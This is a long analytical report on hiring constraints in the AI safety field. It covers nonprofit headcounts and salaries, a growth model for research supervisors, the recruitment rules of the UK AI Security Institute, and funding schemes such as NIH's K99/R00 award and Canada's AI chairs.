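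Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on hiring problems, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. Many of them wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications. Their accounts are good evidence of cautious hiring, but weaker evidence about research posts.

Application counts exaggerate the competition for posts because the same people apply many times. If 1,000 people each apply for 10 of 20 open posts, each post attracts 500 applications on average, although there are only 50 people per post. Even then, 980 people are left without a post, and some of them will be good. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argues that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants takes the best one and rejects many who are nearly as capable, some of whom eventually give up and find other work.

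This explains why good applicants fail to get jobs, but not why the jobs stay empty. Part of the reason is that many vacancies are for senior people while many applicants are junior. Caution can produce the same result even among suitable applicants. Let B be the benefit of a good hire compared with leaving the post empty, C the cost of a bad one, and p the chance that a candidate turns out well. Hiring is worthwhile if

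p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a bad hire harms an employer three times as much as a good one benefits it, because a supervisor loses months trying to help the new hire. The employer should then hire only people with more than a 75% chance of success. If 20 candidates each have a 60% chance, it will reject all of them, although about 12 would have done well.

Employers can escape this by learning more about each candidate. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, but others had seen candidates with impressive CVs do poorly in trials. Applicants can also use AI to tailor a CV to any advertisement. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, relies on direct tests of ability. Its *Careers* page lists coding tests, take-home work and a trial of about two days in its office, and METR generally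 pays candidates for work tests and trials. Trials also take staff time, so a group short of senior people cannot run many.

The people who conducted the 2026 interviews suspect that employers weigh the harm from a bad hire more carefully than the harm from a vacancy. They have a point when an employer expects dangerous AI within a few years, because each month without a researcher then matters more. In the example, if a good hire helped as much as a bad hire hurt, the required chance that a hire turns out well would drop to 50%, and all 20 candidates would meet it.

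Some employers doubt that the best people apply. *Building a high talent density organization*, a set of recommendations for the nonprofit SaferAI, advises searching employees' networks and programmes such as MATS for exceptional people, then persuading them to join. An employer who believes this may leave a post unfilled despite several rounds of good applicants.

### Headcounts, growth and money

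METR has grown at about the same rate as the field. Its *Technical Recruiter* advertisement, online by November 2024, put its staff at about 20, and its *Operations Lead* advertisement, online by April 2025, put it at about 25. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported 30 in April 2026. By late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. Its staff therefore grew by at least 60% in two years, or about 26% a year.

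Donors have mostly kept up with this growth. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, the group's first funding on that scale. The following year, METR co-founder Beth Barnes wrote that the main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, though fundraising also limited recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies were raising pay so fast.

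METR advertises a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role. At the bottom of that range, 25 technical staff would cost $7.2 million a year in salaries alone, so $17 million would pay them for less than two and a half years. METR also limits the money it can raise by refusing funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. In 2025, Barnes was willing to accept donations from some of the companies' employees, but METR now refuses those too.

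METR still hired new staff in 2026, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June credits this hiring to donors and strong interest from candidates. Few fellows have a doctorate, so many could not have competed for those jobs on equal terms.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, is trying to grow much faster. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year of January 2026. By July, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, 20 of them technical, including a head of engineering, a project manager and a policy researcher. At a steady pace towards 30, FAR.AI would have had 22 or 23 researchers by then, so it was somewhat behind.

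Lack of money probably did not hold FAR.AI back. The $30 million would pay 43 people $200,000 each for about three and a half years. In May 2026, a FAR.AI advertisement on the job board Jobera (2026) offered $170,000 to $270,000 for a research lead to set an agenda and mentor other researchers. Even the top of that range is below the lowest salary METR advertised for its technical post. A group with enough money to expand can therefore still struggle to attract supervisors at the salaries it has chosen to pay. FAR.AI also plans to train more than 20 fellows a year, who will need time from some of the same senior people.

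Apollo Research changed its legal form partly to grow. In December 2024 it still told donors that it had room for more funding (Apollo Research, *Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission that can take money from investors (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors offered more than it wanted to raise in its first round. In May 2026 it had three people in its new San Francisco office, aimed to have at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open a Washington office (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Some of the new jobs will be in a product team that sells software for monitoring coding agents, so not all of the investors' money will go into research posts.

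A group can also grow by hiring another group's senior staff. Redwood Research is a nonprofit known for its work on control. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes an investigation that Redwood's chief scientist carried out with two METR employees in August 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who has held that title at Redwood, appeared on METR's list of technical staff in November. A move like that transfers a supervisor from one group to another, so the field as a whole can train no more juniors than before.

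Across the field, funding seems to matter most for paying the salaries of senior people. Kairos gave more available funding as one reason for its expansion in 2026. However, funders are also short of staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, who together give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. Longview Philanthropy, one of these funders, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year.

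### A model of the supervision limit

If supervisors are scarce, the field can grow only as fast as it produces or attracts more of them. Suppose each supervisor takes on m juniors a year, and a share q of them become supervisors T years later. The supervisors who qualify today started under the smaller number of supervisors there were T years ago. With S(t) supervisors at time t, the number added per year is therefore

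q × m × S(t − T)

If the number of supervisors grows at a steady rate r, S(t − T) is smaller than S(t) by a factor of e^(−rT), which gives

r = q × m × e^(−rT)

If each supervisor trains two juniors a year, and a tenth of those juniors become supervisors after four years, the number of supervisors grows at a rate r of about 12% a year. If that tenth could become supervisors at once, r would be 20%. These rates are continuously compounded, so 12% means about 13% more supervisors after a year.

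The values are invented, but two juniors a year is a reasonable load. If all of them need guidance for the full four years, each supervisor has about six at a time. The table shows how much the result depends on the other assumptions. In the last two rows, some supervisors also leave each year, which subtracts the share who leave from the right-hand side of the equation.

| Assumptions | Growth rate of supervisors |
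|---|---|
| Two juniors a year, 10% become supervisors after four years | 12% |
| Same, but training takes two years | 15% |
| Same as the first row, but four juniors a year | 19% |
| Same as the first row, but 5% of supervisors leave each year | 9% |
| Same as the first row, but 10% of supervisors leave each year | 6% |

Doubling the number of juniors does not double the growth rate of the number of supervisors, because the extra juniors still take four years to qualify. If a fifth of supervisors left each year, for AI companies or anywhere else, training would only replace those who left.

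Fellowships have expanded much faster than 13% a year. The size of a MATS cohort grew by about 29% a year between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, and that doesn't count the third cohort MATS now runs. If fellowships kept growing at that rate and the number of supervisors grew at the rate in the first row of the table, the number of fellows per supervisor would double in about five years.

The field has also grown faster than the first row implies. McAleese found that the number of technical jobs was growing by 21% a year. For the number of supervisors to grow at that rate through training alone, about 20% of juniors would have to become supervisors within four years, twice the share assumed. Nobody has measured the true share. Five of CHAI's 15 former doctoral students are professors or lead nonprofits, but CHAI's students were highly selected, and most people in the field have had less training.

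Groups can also take on more juniors than the model allows by giving each one less attention. If the number of posts grows by 21% a year and the number of supervisors by 13%, a supervisor with six juniors now will have about eight in four years. The large teams at AI companies suggest this is already happening there, though a manager with 18 reports may leave much of the daily guidance to other senior researchers.

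The model's most important omission is people who can already supervise when they arrive, such as professors who switch fields or research leads from industry. If they add 5% to the number of supervisors each year, they offset departures of 5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that research managers are especially hard to find but do not need to be outstanding researchers. A good manager from another science could take over planning and some of the coaching, giving senior researchers more time to judge ideas. Recruiting such people would raise growth immediately, while a larger intake of juniors produces no new supervisors for four years.

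### Whether AI agents loosen the limit

The model also assumes that the work of juniors and supervisors stays the same, but it has already changed. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more weight on judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

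At the time of the interviews, technical employers still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. These predictions come from a small group, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its similar study from 2024 had held up.

Agents have improved enough since then to make the prediction credible. In mid-2025 Schons and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempt the same three-day task as the consultancies, eight times each. Every attempt scored between 30% and 40%, below the 50% needed for even a conditional recommendation. In spring 2026 METR found that agents at AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. METR also tracks how long a task agents can complete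 reliably, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The Star reported that by April 2026 this length was doubling every three to four months, compared with roughly every seven months before. But agents were still much weaker at strategic judgement.

Agents are therefore taking over the work of juniors faster than the work of supervisors. This could let a supervisor do much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February notes that many software developers now run agents on several tasks at once. A senior researcher could likewise have agents test several ideas overnight, instead of waiting weeks for a junior to test one.

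Supervisors might also guide more people. A supervisor who has 12 hours a week for juniors and spends two hours on each can guide six. If agents answered the juniors' programming questions and saved the supervisor half an hour per person, the supervisor could guide eight. In the model, the number of supervisors then grows by 15% a year instead of 12%.

The saving will be smaller if somebody has to check the agents' work, since a failed experiment can look like a successful one. Employers told Teichman that senior engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and build programs that others later have to rewrite. A junior with an agent could therefore need more supervision than one without. Alignment research may be especially prone to this problem because it is often hard to tell whether a safety method has worked.

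A more lasting problem is that juniors learn by doing the tasks that agents now do. A new researcher who spends a month on an experiment finds out why it failed and gets better at predicting which ideas will work. If a supervisor gives the experiment to an agent, the group gets its result sooner but nobody gets the practice. If groups took on half as many juniors for this reason, the number of supervisors would grow by about 7% a year instead of 12%. Growth would fall just as much if groups hired the same number of juniors but half as many learned to work independently. If the share who become supervisors halved but each supervisor guided eight people instead of six, growth would still fall to 9%.

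But agents could also speed up learning. Gleave argues for a doctorate because of the frequent feedback it provides, and a junior who can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test one gets more feedback. If this cut the training period from four years to two, the number of supervisors would grow by 15% a year. The outcome depends largely on how juniors use the agents. They practise the judgement that employers want when they choose the experiments, predict the results and work out why their predictions failed, but not when they only pass on a supervisor's instructions.

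In the next few years, AI agents will probably let each senior researcher do more research with fewer juniors. Groups would then publish more and hire fewer fellows, which would leave fewer supervisors later. If training takes four years, the supervisors of 2030 are the juniors of 2026. A nonprofit that keeps hiring juniors to prevent this shortage pays for their training, but an AI company may hire them away just as they become able to supervise.

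## Government AI institutes: headcount, pay and eligibility

Fellows can also work on alignment in government. The main government employer is Britain's AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak created as prime minister in 2023. Its researchers test AI models and study how to make them safer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. The institute also gets access to models that university researchers rarely have. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model.

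### How much the institute can grow

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, according to its *About* page. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, but probably meant only the technical staff. The technical staff outnumber the 85 technical safety researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, although many of the institute's staff work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and would not call themselves alignment researchers.

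In October 2025 the institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, enough to maintain current operations but not to expand. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without specifying the period or the number of posts. If the institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million.

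Technical salaries use only part of the budget, and much of the rest presumably goes on other staff, computing power and grants to outside researchers. If all 100 technical staff earned £145,000, the top of the normal scale, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year before payroll taxes. At that cost per person, an extra £40 million a year would pay for 240 more people, probably far more than the institute could find and supervise.

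In October 2026, shortly before the Treasury's announcement, the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings. At least four were only invitations to express interest in future posts. Two others were for team leads and one was for a senior software engineer. A fellow who had done one research project would have found little to apply for, though the new money may change that.

### Pay

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for researchers who study how to control AI agents, sets out five pay levels. Each combines a civil service base salary with a "technical allowance". At the lowest level, the allowance raises a base of £39,850 to between £65,000 and £75,000. At the highest, it nearly doubles the base, for a total of £145,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

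The lowest level is worth about $87,000 to $101,000, so a fellow on a MATS extension, which pays at an annual rate of $92,000, would take little or no pay cut by moving there. But the highest level is worth about $195,000, which is slightly less than the annual rate of Anthropic's stipend for fellows in the United States and far below METR's advertised salary range for technical staff, which starts at $286,000.

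The pay scale therefore makes it hardest to recruit experienced researchers, whom the institute would also need to supervise more fellows. Many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Senior recruits may also have to give up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

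Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*) that the civil service's rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff. He thinks that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, as the civil service does, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. This is plausible, because the employers MATS interviewed relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, and recruiters can't ask for a recommendation without knowing the applicant's name.

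The institute has avoided some of these problems. It has tried "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping the usual interviews and oversight. According to its careers page, applicants for technical jobs can expect one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. That is fewer stages than some nonprofits use.

### Nationality, clearance and location

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for policy and operations jobs need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status in Britain or another qualifying link. A Canadian fellow could apply for a policy job, but an American who had just finished a fellowship in London usually could not.

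Security clearance is a greater obstacle for foreign researchers. Everyone the institute appoints must pass a basic check, and according to its 2026 advertisement, the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. The counter-terrorism check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A foreigner who came to London for a 12-week MATS fellowship and stayed for a 12-month extension would be about nine months short. Someone who had spent three years at a British university would probably qualify.

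The highest level of vetting usually requires ten years of residence. Wallich says that slow and restrictive clearance procedures can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. A foreign fellow might therefore get a job at the institute but be unable to do some of its most sensitive work.

Being young or foreign doesn't rule anyone out, however. Xander Davies, who heads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard.

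The length of the commitment also matters to fellows who plan to return to university. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a copy of one of the institute's advertisements, specifies at least 24 months, four days a week, with part of each week in the London office. A fellow who expected to start a doctorate the following autumn would have to postpone it to take that job.

Location and citizenship restrict hiring elsewhere too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people working on American policy generally have to spend much of their time in Washington, and those working on European policy will probably have to live in Brussels. Some public posts also require citizenship, a clearance, or a degree in law or policy. These requirements are likely to matter at the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces EU rules for general-purpose AI models. The British institute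 has no regulatory power, so it has less need for people who can apply a law.

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The New York Times reported that it would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. If it employed as many technical staff per dollar as the British institute, it would have about a dozen. Even if it spent its whole budget on salaries of $200,000, it could employ only 50 people.

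### Changes of government and priorities

A government can also change what an institute is for. In February 2025, the British technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* later reported that a former official from GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, had taken charge, which it said would probably reinforce the focus on national security.

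The institute has since moved departments as well, and the government's page for the AI Security Institute now lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. By September, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) was sent, the minister for AI also had a post there. Such a move need not affect research, but it can leave job applicants unsure who will set the institute's priorities during a two-year stay.

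So far the institute has continued its work on alignment and control, and in October 2026 it advertised a job leading research on risks from AI agents. The following month it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. An alignment fellow probably has a better chance of finding relevant work there than the institute's 2025 change of name suggested, though someone who studies attacks on computer networks has more teams to choose from.

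### Who joins and who leaves

Several alumni of MATS hold senior jobs at the institute. MATS's profiles *Joseph Bloom* and *Alan Cooney* describe alumni who have led teams there. Bloom's team studies how to see what a model is doing internally, and Cooney's assesses the abilities of the most advanced models. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists a third alumnus, Asa Cooper Stickland, who works on control and now mentors fellows.

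All three had experience besides a fellowship. Bloom had maintained a software library for interpretability research, Cooney had founded and sold a company, and Cooper Stickland had a doctorate and a postdoc. A doctorate does not seem essential, since Bloom's profile mentions only a double degree from Melbourne. But these cases suggest that a fellowship is more useful as an addition to other experience than as a substitute for it. They do not show what share of the 100 technical staff came through fellowships.

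The evidence on departures is just as limited. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit where he manages a fellowship. Neither joined an AI company, but two cases are too few to show how often departing staff do. Both still work on AI safety, so the field kept them even though the institute lost experienced staff.

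### Technical knowledge and experience of government

Governance employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. The employers thought people learned much of this only by working in government, and recommended that fellowships place participants in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. MATS interviewed few governance employers, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites other unpublished data that also point to a shortage of people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

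*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. Most of these fellowships receive plenty of applications, but at least a few have admitted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met even their basic requirements.

McAleese's figures imply roughly 150 new non-technical posts a year, so if there are 500 graduates a year, they would outnumber new jobs by about three to one. The real ratio may be lower, because his census leaves out ordinary government departments, which graduates can also join.

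Governments can also get the combination they want by teaching their own officials about AI. Wallich and a colleague developed a course at the institute that has reached more than 400 civil servants, almost as many people as the governance fellowships may train in a year. A short course may be enough for many policy jobs, though it won't turn an official into an alignment researcher. Officials also already understand government and meet the nationality rules. When departments fill vacancies this way, fewer are left for fellows.

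### Audits and new duties

New rules could create jobs in government and at organisations that check AI companies. The one closest to taking effect is a voluntary agreement. In December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Nobody can train an auditor in a few weeks, so the first contracts will have to go to people who already work at evaluation groups, consultancies or similar firms.

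The audits will create lasting jobs only if they continue and the auditors need more staff. If each of the six companies paid for a permanent team of ten, there would be 60 posts, but some of the people hired would come from groups such as METR, which would then need to replace them. The consulting firms that Schons and colleagues studied wanted a senior alignment researcher to direct such work, so audits would also increase demand for senior researchers, who are the scarcest people in the field.

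Bills in Congress could create more government posts, but none has become law. Transformer described three major proposals in December 2026, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. One, a discussion draft, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would then have to compete with those companies to recruit people who understand frontier models.

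Britain's plans are also mostly proposals. Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He suggested that the experts could work inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government has committed the AI Security Institute to publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, but existing staff can write those. The government has not said how many inspectors its proposal would need.

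### How many people governments might hire each year

The British institute's yearly hiring depends on how long people stay and how much of the new money is spent on posts. The table starts from 100 technical staff. An average stay of two years would match the minimum stay in the cyber security advertisement, while an average of four would mean many people stay well beyond it. The last two rows show hiring if staff numbers grow by two-thirds over three years, in line with the budget.

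| Assumptions | Technical hires a year |
|---|---|
| No growth, average stay of four years | 25 |
| No growth, average stay of two years | 50 |
| Growth of two-thirds over three years, average stay of four years | About 55 |
| Same growth, average stay of two years | About 90 |

The range of 25 to 90 is wide mainly because it relies on guesses about how long staff stay. The lower half is more likely, since the institute may spend much of the £120 million on computing power and outside research, and its pay scale will make it hard to find enough senior people. At the same turnover rates, an American center with a dozen technical staff would hire three to six people a year. These figures leave out the EU AI Office and institutes in countries such as Canada, France and Japan, so the worldwide total is higher.

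Fellows will not get all of these jobs. If half of the British posts were junior enough for them, 12 to 45 fellows a year could join the institute, or 1% to 5% of the 900 to 1,300 newcomers who finish a full-time fellowship. Foreign fellows would have the best chance of getting technical jobs that don't require vetting.

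## Programmes that paid for posts instead of trainees

A funder who wants more alignment research at universities can pay for many short training places or for a few lasting posts. Foundations have mostly paid for students, postdocs and fixed-term projects. NIH, the Canadian government and several American universities have tried paying for posts.

### What the same money buys

A 12-week MATS fellowship costs $19,200 in stipend and up to $48,000 in computing, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. The table shows the estimated cost of a computing professor with four doctoral students over ten years. The estimate uses the median salary of an American assistant professor, extended to twelve months, and the start-up money that NIH gives some new biomedical professors. The figure for students includes the $50,000 a year that the Future of Life Institute allows for living costs and research,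 plus an assumed $40,000 a year for tuition and fees.

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Professor's salary, $171,000 a year | $1.7 million |
| Benefits, assumed to be 30% of salary | $0.5 million |
| Start-up money, $250,000 a year for three years | $0.75 million |
| Four doctoral students, $90,000 a year each | $3.6 million |
| Total | About $6.6 million |

For $6.6 million, a funder could pay for 98 fellows who used their full computing allowance, or about 340 who used none. Housing, meals and staff might double the cost of a fellow who used no computing, so a realistic number is between 100 and 200. At 480 hours each, 150 fellows would do about 36 person-years of research. The professor's students would have 40 person-years between them, minus time for courses and teaching, and six to eight of them would finish a doctorate.

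The research time is therefore similar, but the professorship also adds a job and a supervisor. If the university keeps the professor for another 20 years, it will pay about $4.4 million in salary and benefits. A funder who wanted to guarantee the post permanently would need an endowment of about $5.6 million for salary and benefits alone, assuming the university spends 4% of it a year.

Recruiting a famous professor costs more. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs programme pays C$10 million over seven years, according to Canada's industry department (ISED, 2022), or roughly US$1 million a year, compared with $660,000 in the example.

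The best reason to prefer fellowships is that some fellows start organisations. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni helped to start one. If the same were true of the 150 fellows, those 15 people might create more jobs than one professorship. But MATS's early fellows entered a field with few organisations, and extra fellows admitted now would probably start fewer than they did.

### An award that follows a postdoc into a faculty job

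NIH created the K99/R00 award in 2006. It supports a postdoc for up to two years (the K99 phase) and then provides $250,000 a year for up to three more (the R00 phase). NIH releases the R00 money only if a university gives the holder a tenure-track or equivalent post.

*Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) reports about 230 awards a year, which together cost up to $250 million, or $1.1 million each. Of the 3,456 awards made to postdocs outside NIH's own laboratories through 2021, 78% had led to the faculty phase by the end of 2022. The share is 89% if we leave out people who may still have been in the first phase. By comparison, 21% to 31% of all biomedical postdocs become professors, depending on the definition.

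NIH chooses award holders from a pool of strong applicants, so the award may not be the cause of much of this difference. Its cancer institute funded an average of about 21% of applications a year from 2007 to 2022, and 15.5% (38 of 245) in 2024 (Gulf Coast Consortia's *K99 Funding info and links 2024* (2026)).

Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, compared award holders with unsuccessful applicants from 2007 to 2017. They treated applying for an NIH research project grant as a sign of independence, because universities seldom let postdocs apply. Reviewers discuss only the better half of applications, roughly.

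| Group | Applied for an NIH research grant by 2022 | Won an R01 or equivalent by 2022 | Median years from doctorate to first application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award holders | 89.8% | 65.6% | 8 |
| Unsuccessful, application discussed | 55.9% | 32.4% | 8 |
| Unsuccessful, application not discussed | 47.7% | 18.6% | 9 |

Comparing the two unsuccessful groups gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. Reviewers thought one group clearly better than the other, yet the two differ by only 8 percentage points in reaching independence. Award holders are 34 points ahead of the better group. If the difference in ability between award holders and the better group is similar to that between the two unsuccessful groups, selection explains about a quarter of the 34 points. By the same reasoning, it explains about two-fifths of the award holders' lead in winning an R01.

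Even so, the award's effect on independence is probably smaller than the remaining 26 points. Almost 40% of awards went to people who had revised and resubmitted an application. They count as winners, so the comparison group contains only people who never won, including those who gave up on academia after one rejection. The measure also misses unsuccessful applicants who became professors abroad or relied on other funders. And the award did not help people become independent sooner, which was one of its main purposes.

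In a survey by Schmidt and colleagues, 95% of the 193 holders who replied said the award had helped them compete for a post. It may well have helped them win posts that would otherwise have gone to other candidates. An R00 brings up to $750,000, including overheads, which might persuade a department to open a post it would otherwise have delayed, but neither study tested this.

The NIH award is a promising model for alignment because the holder can take the money anywhere. Holders did the first phase at 256 institutions and took faculty posts at 357. An alignment version could put alignment supervisors in departments that have none. Ten awards a year of the same size would cost $11 million, or 7% of what Coefficient Giving's team for training and similar programmes gave away in 2025.

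However, three years of faculty funding would probably be too little. Woitowich and colleagues found that holders typically took between 4.6 and 7.4 years from the start of the R00 phase to win a major NIH grant, depending on the group. A new alignment professor could face a similar wait, with fewer funders to apply to.

### Canada's AI chairs

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, has used federal money since 2018 to recruit AI professors and to keep those already in Canada. Of its 105 chairs in March 2021, 55 were recruits and 50 were people their universities wanted to retain. In May 2026 it had 143 chairs, after spending C$24 million on 22 new chairs and 20 renewals (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

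That is about C$570,000 per chair for a five-year term, or C$114,000 a year. The figure is low because a chair mostly adds to a job a university already pays for. At one of the three institutes that distribute the money, 42% of it went to graduate students and 40% to extra pay for professors, according to ISED. The programme has therefore probably created far fewer than 143 professorships.

The programme may still have kept people in Canada. In ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 61% of the chairs surveyed had considered a post abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without the money. But professors who hope for a renewal have reason to give such answers, and considering a post abroad doesn't mean they would have taken one. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022 while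 the programme was growing. Other countries were expanding faster, and Canada's share might have fallen further without the programme.

The chairs also produce trainees. In 2023–24, 129 chairs supervised 310 students who graduated, or 2.4 each. The total was nearly twice the government's target. Many were presumably master's students, but a country that funds professors this way will still need jobs for the people they train.

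ISED does not report how many chairs work on safety. If the proportion matched safety's 6.4% share of recent conference papers, there would be about nine. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, mentions two professors with renewed chairs. The University of Toronto's David Duvenaud studies AI safety, while Jeff Clune recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that is trying to build self-improving AI. A funder who supports AI professors in general may therefore also support capabilities work. But the people ISED interviewed valued the five-year funding partly because it lets professors change direction quickly, and they gave safety as an example.

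Canada has a separate research programme for AI safety, but it has paid for temporary jobs. Its first ten grants provided C$100,000 each for one year and supported up to two postdocs per project (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, enough for about four chairs.

The chairs programme nearly ended. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes asked the government for another C$186 million. The government had still not agreed ten months later, when CIFAR allocated the last of its money. In June 2026, the government promised about 70 more positions in a new national strategy (Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*).

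### Universities that hire for AI

Johns Hopkins University has the largest of these plans. The Daily Record (2024) reported that the university intended to hire about 110 professors over five years for a new institute for data science and AI. In a later advertisement, the university raised the number to 150, with salaries of $150,000 to $450,000. It has since appointed a director and advertised for the 2025–26 hiring season. These are signs of progress, but they don't show how many of the 150 posts it has filled.

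One of the institute's seven hiring areas is "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems", and another covers policy, governance and ethics (Johns Hopkins University). If the university divided the posts equally, about 21 would go to the safety area, though many of those would probably concern robots, vehicles or conventional security. If safety's share of the institute's posts matched its share of conference papers, about ten posts would be in alignment.

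The university also plans to enrol 750 doctoral students, according to Sternlicht, or five for each of the 150 new professors. American computing departments overall have three to four per professor. If Johns Hopkins carries out both parts of the plan, it will increase competition for professorships once those students graduate.

Washington University in St. Louis plans to recruit more than 30 professors over three years in four areas: AI governance, the arts and human values, imaging, and AI for science and engineering (*AI Faculty Cluster Hire*). None of the areas is alignment, though the governance area includes technical models of how groups of AI agents behave, which could suit some alignment researchers. The university's arts and sciences departments had until October 2026 to propose searches, so few of the new professors can have started.

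Universities often use "AI" posts to bring the technology into other subjects. The first five core professors at the University of Maryland's AI institute work in philosophy, computer science, public health, bioengineering, and government and politics (University of Maryland, 2026). If 6.4% of the roughly 250 posts planned by Johns Hopkins, Washington University and Canada went to safety, that would be 16 safety posts over several years, about as many as American and Canadian departments probably already fill in one year. A donor who wants to fund alignment professors will have to name the subject in the agreement.

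### Staff scientists and published outcomes

A staff scientist has a long-term research job in somebody else's laboratory. The $6.6 million that would pay for one professor and four students could instead employ three staff scientists for ten years at an assistant professor's pay. Staff scientists can help guide students but don't have to recruit a group of their own, so each post gives one researcher a job without adding several more people who will need one.

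In 2012, an NIH working group led by Shirley Tilghman, then president of Princeton, recommended better pay and standing for staff scientists. According to Good Science Project, a newsletter on research policy, almost nothing changed. The obstacle is that professors usually pay laboratory staff from grants, so a "permanent" job can end when the next application fails. To make the job secure, a university would have to guarantee the salary between grants. Such a guarantee might keep people like the two research engineers who left Berkeley's alignment centre after three years.

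Publishing what happens to trainees would cost much less. A National Academies panel recommended it in 1998, as did Tilghman's group in 2012. Tilghman observed that every committee had only encouraged universities to report, and predicted that "unless you have a stick, this won't happen." Good Science Project proposes that NIH or Congress require universities to report outcomes for every student and postdoc after one, five and ten years.

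Ginther and Rosenbloom cite research suggesting that better career information might reduce the number of people who start a postdoc. The effect could be small, since biomedical students seemed to pay little attention to future jobs when they enrolled, though they may have lacked usable figures.

Funders of alignment fellowships have the leverage that Tilghman wanted, since they can make reporting a condition of a grant. If tracing each fellow took half an hour, one person could trace a year's intake of 2,000 to 2,500 in about seven months. Fellowships would need to report jobs with an outside employer separately from grants, further fellowships and capabilities work, and state how many fellows they could not trace.

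### Romer's case for paying for training

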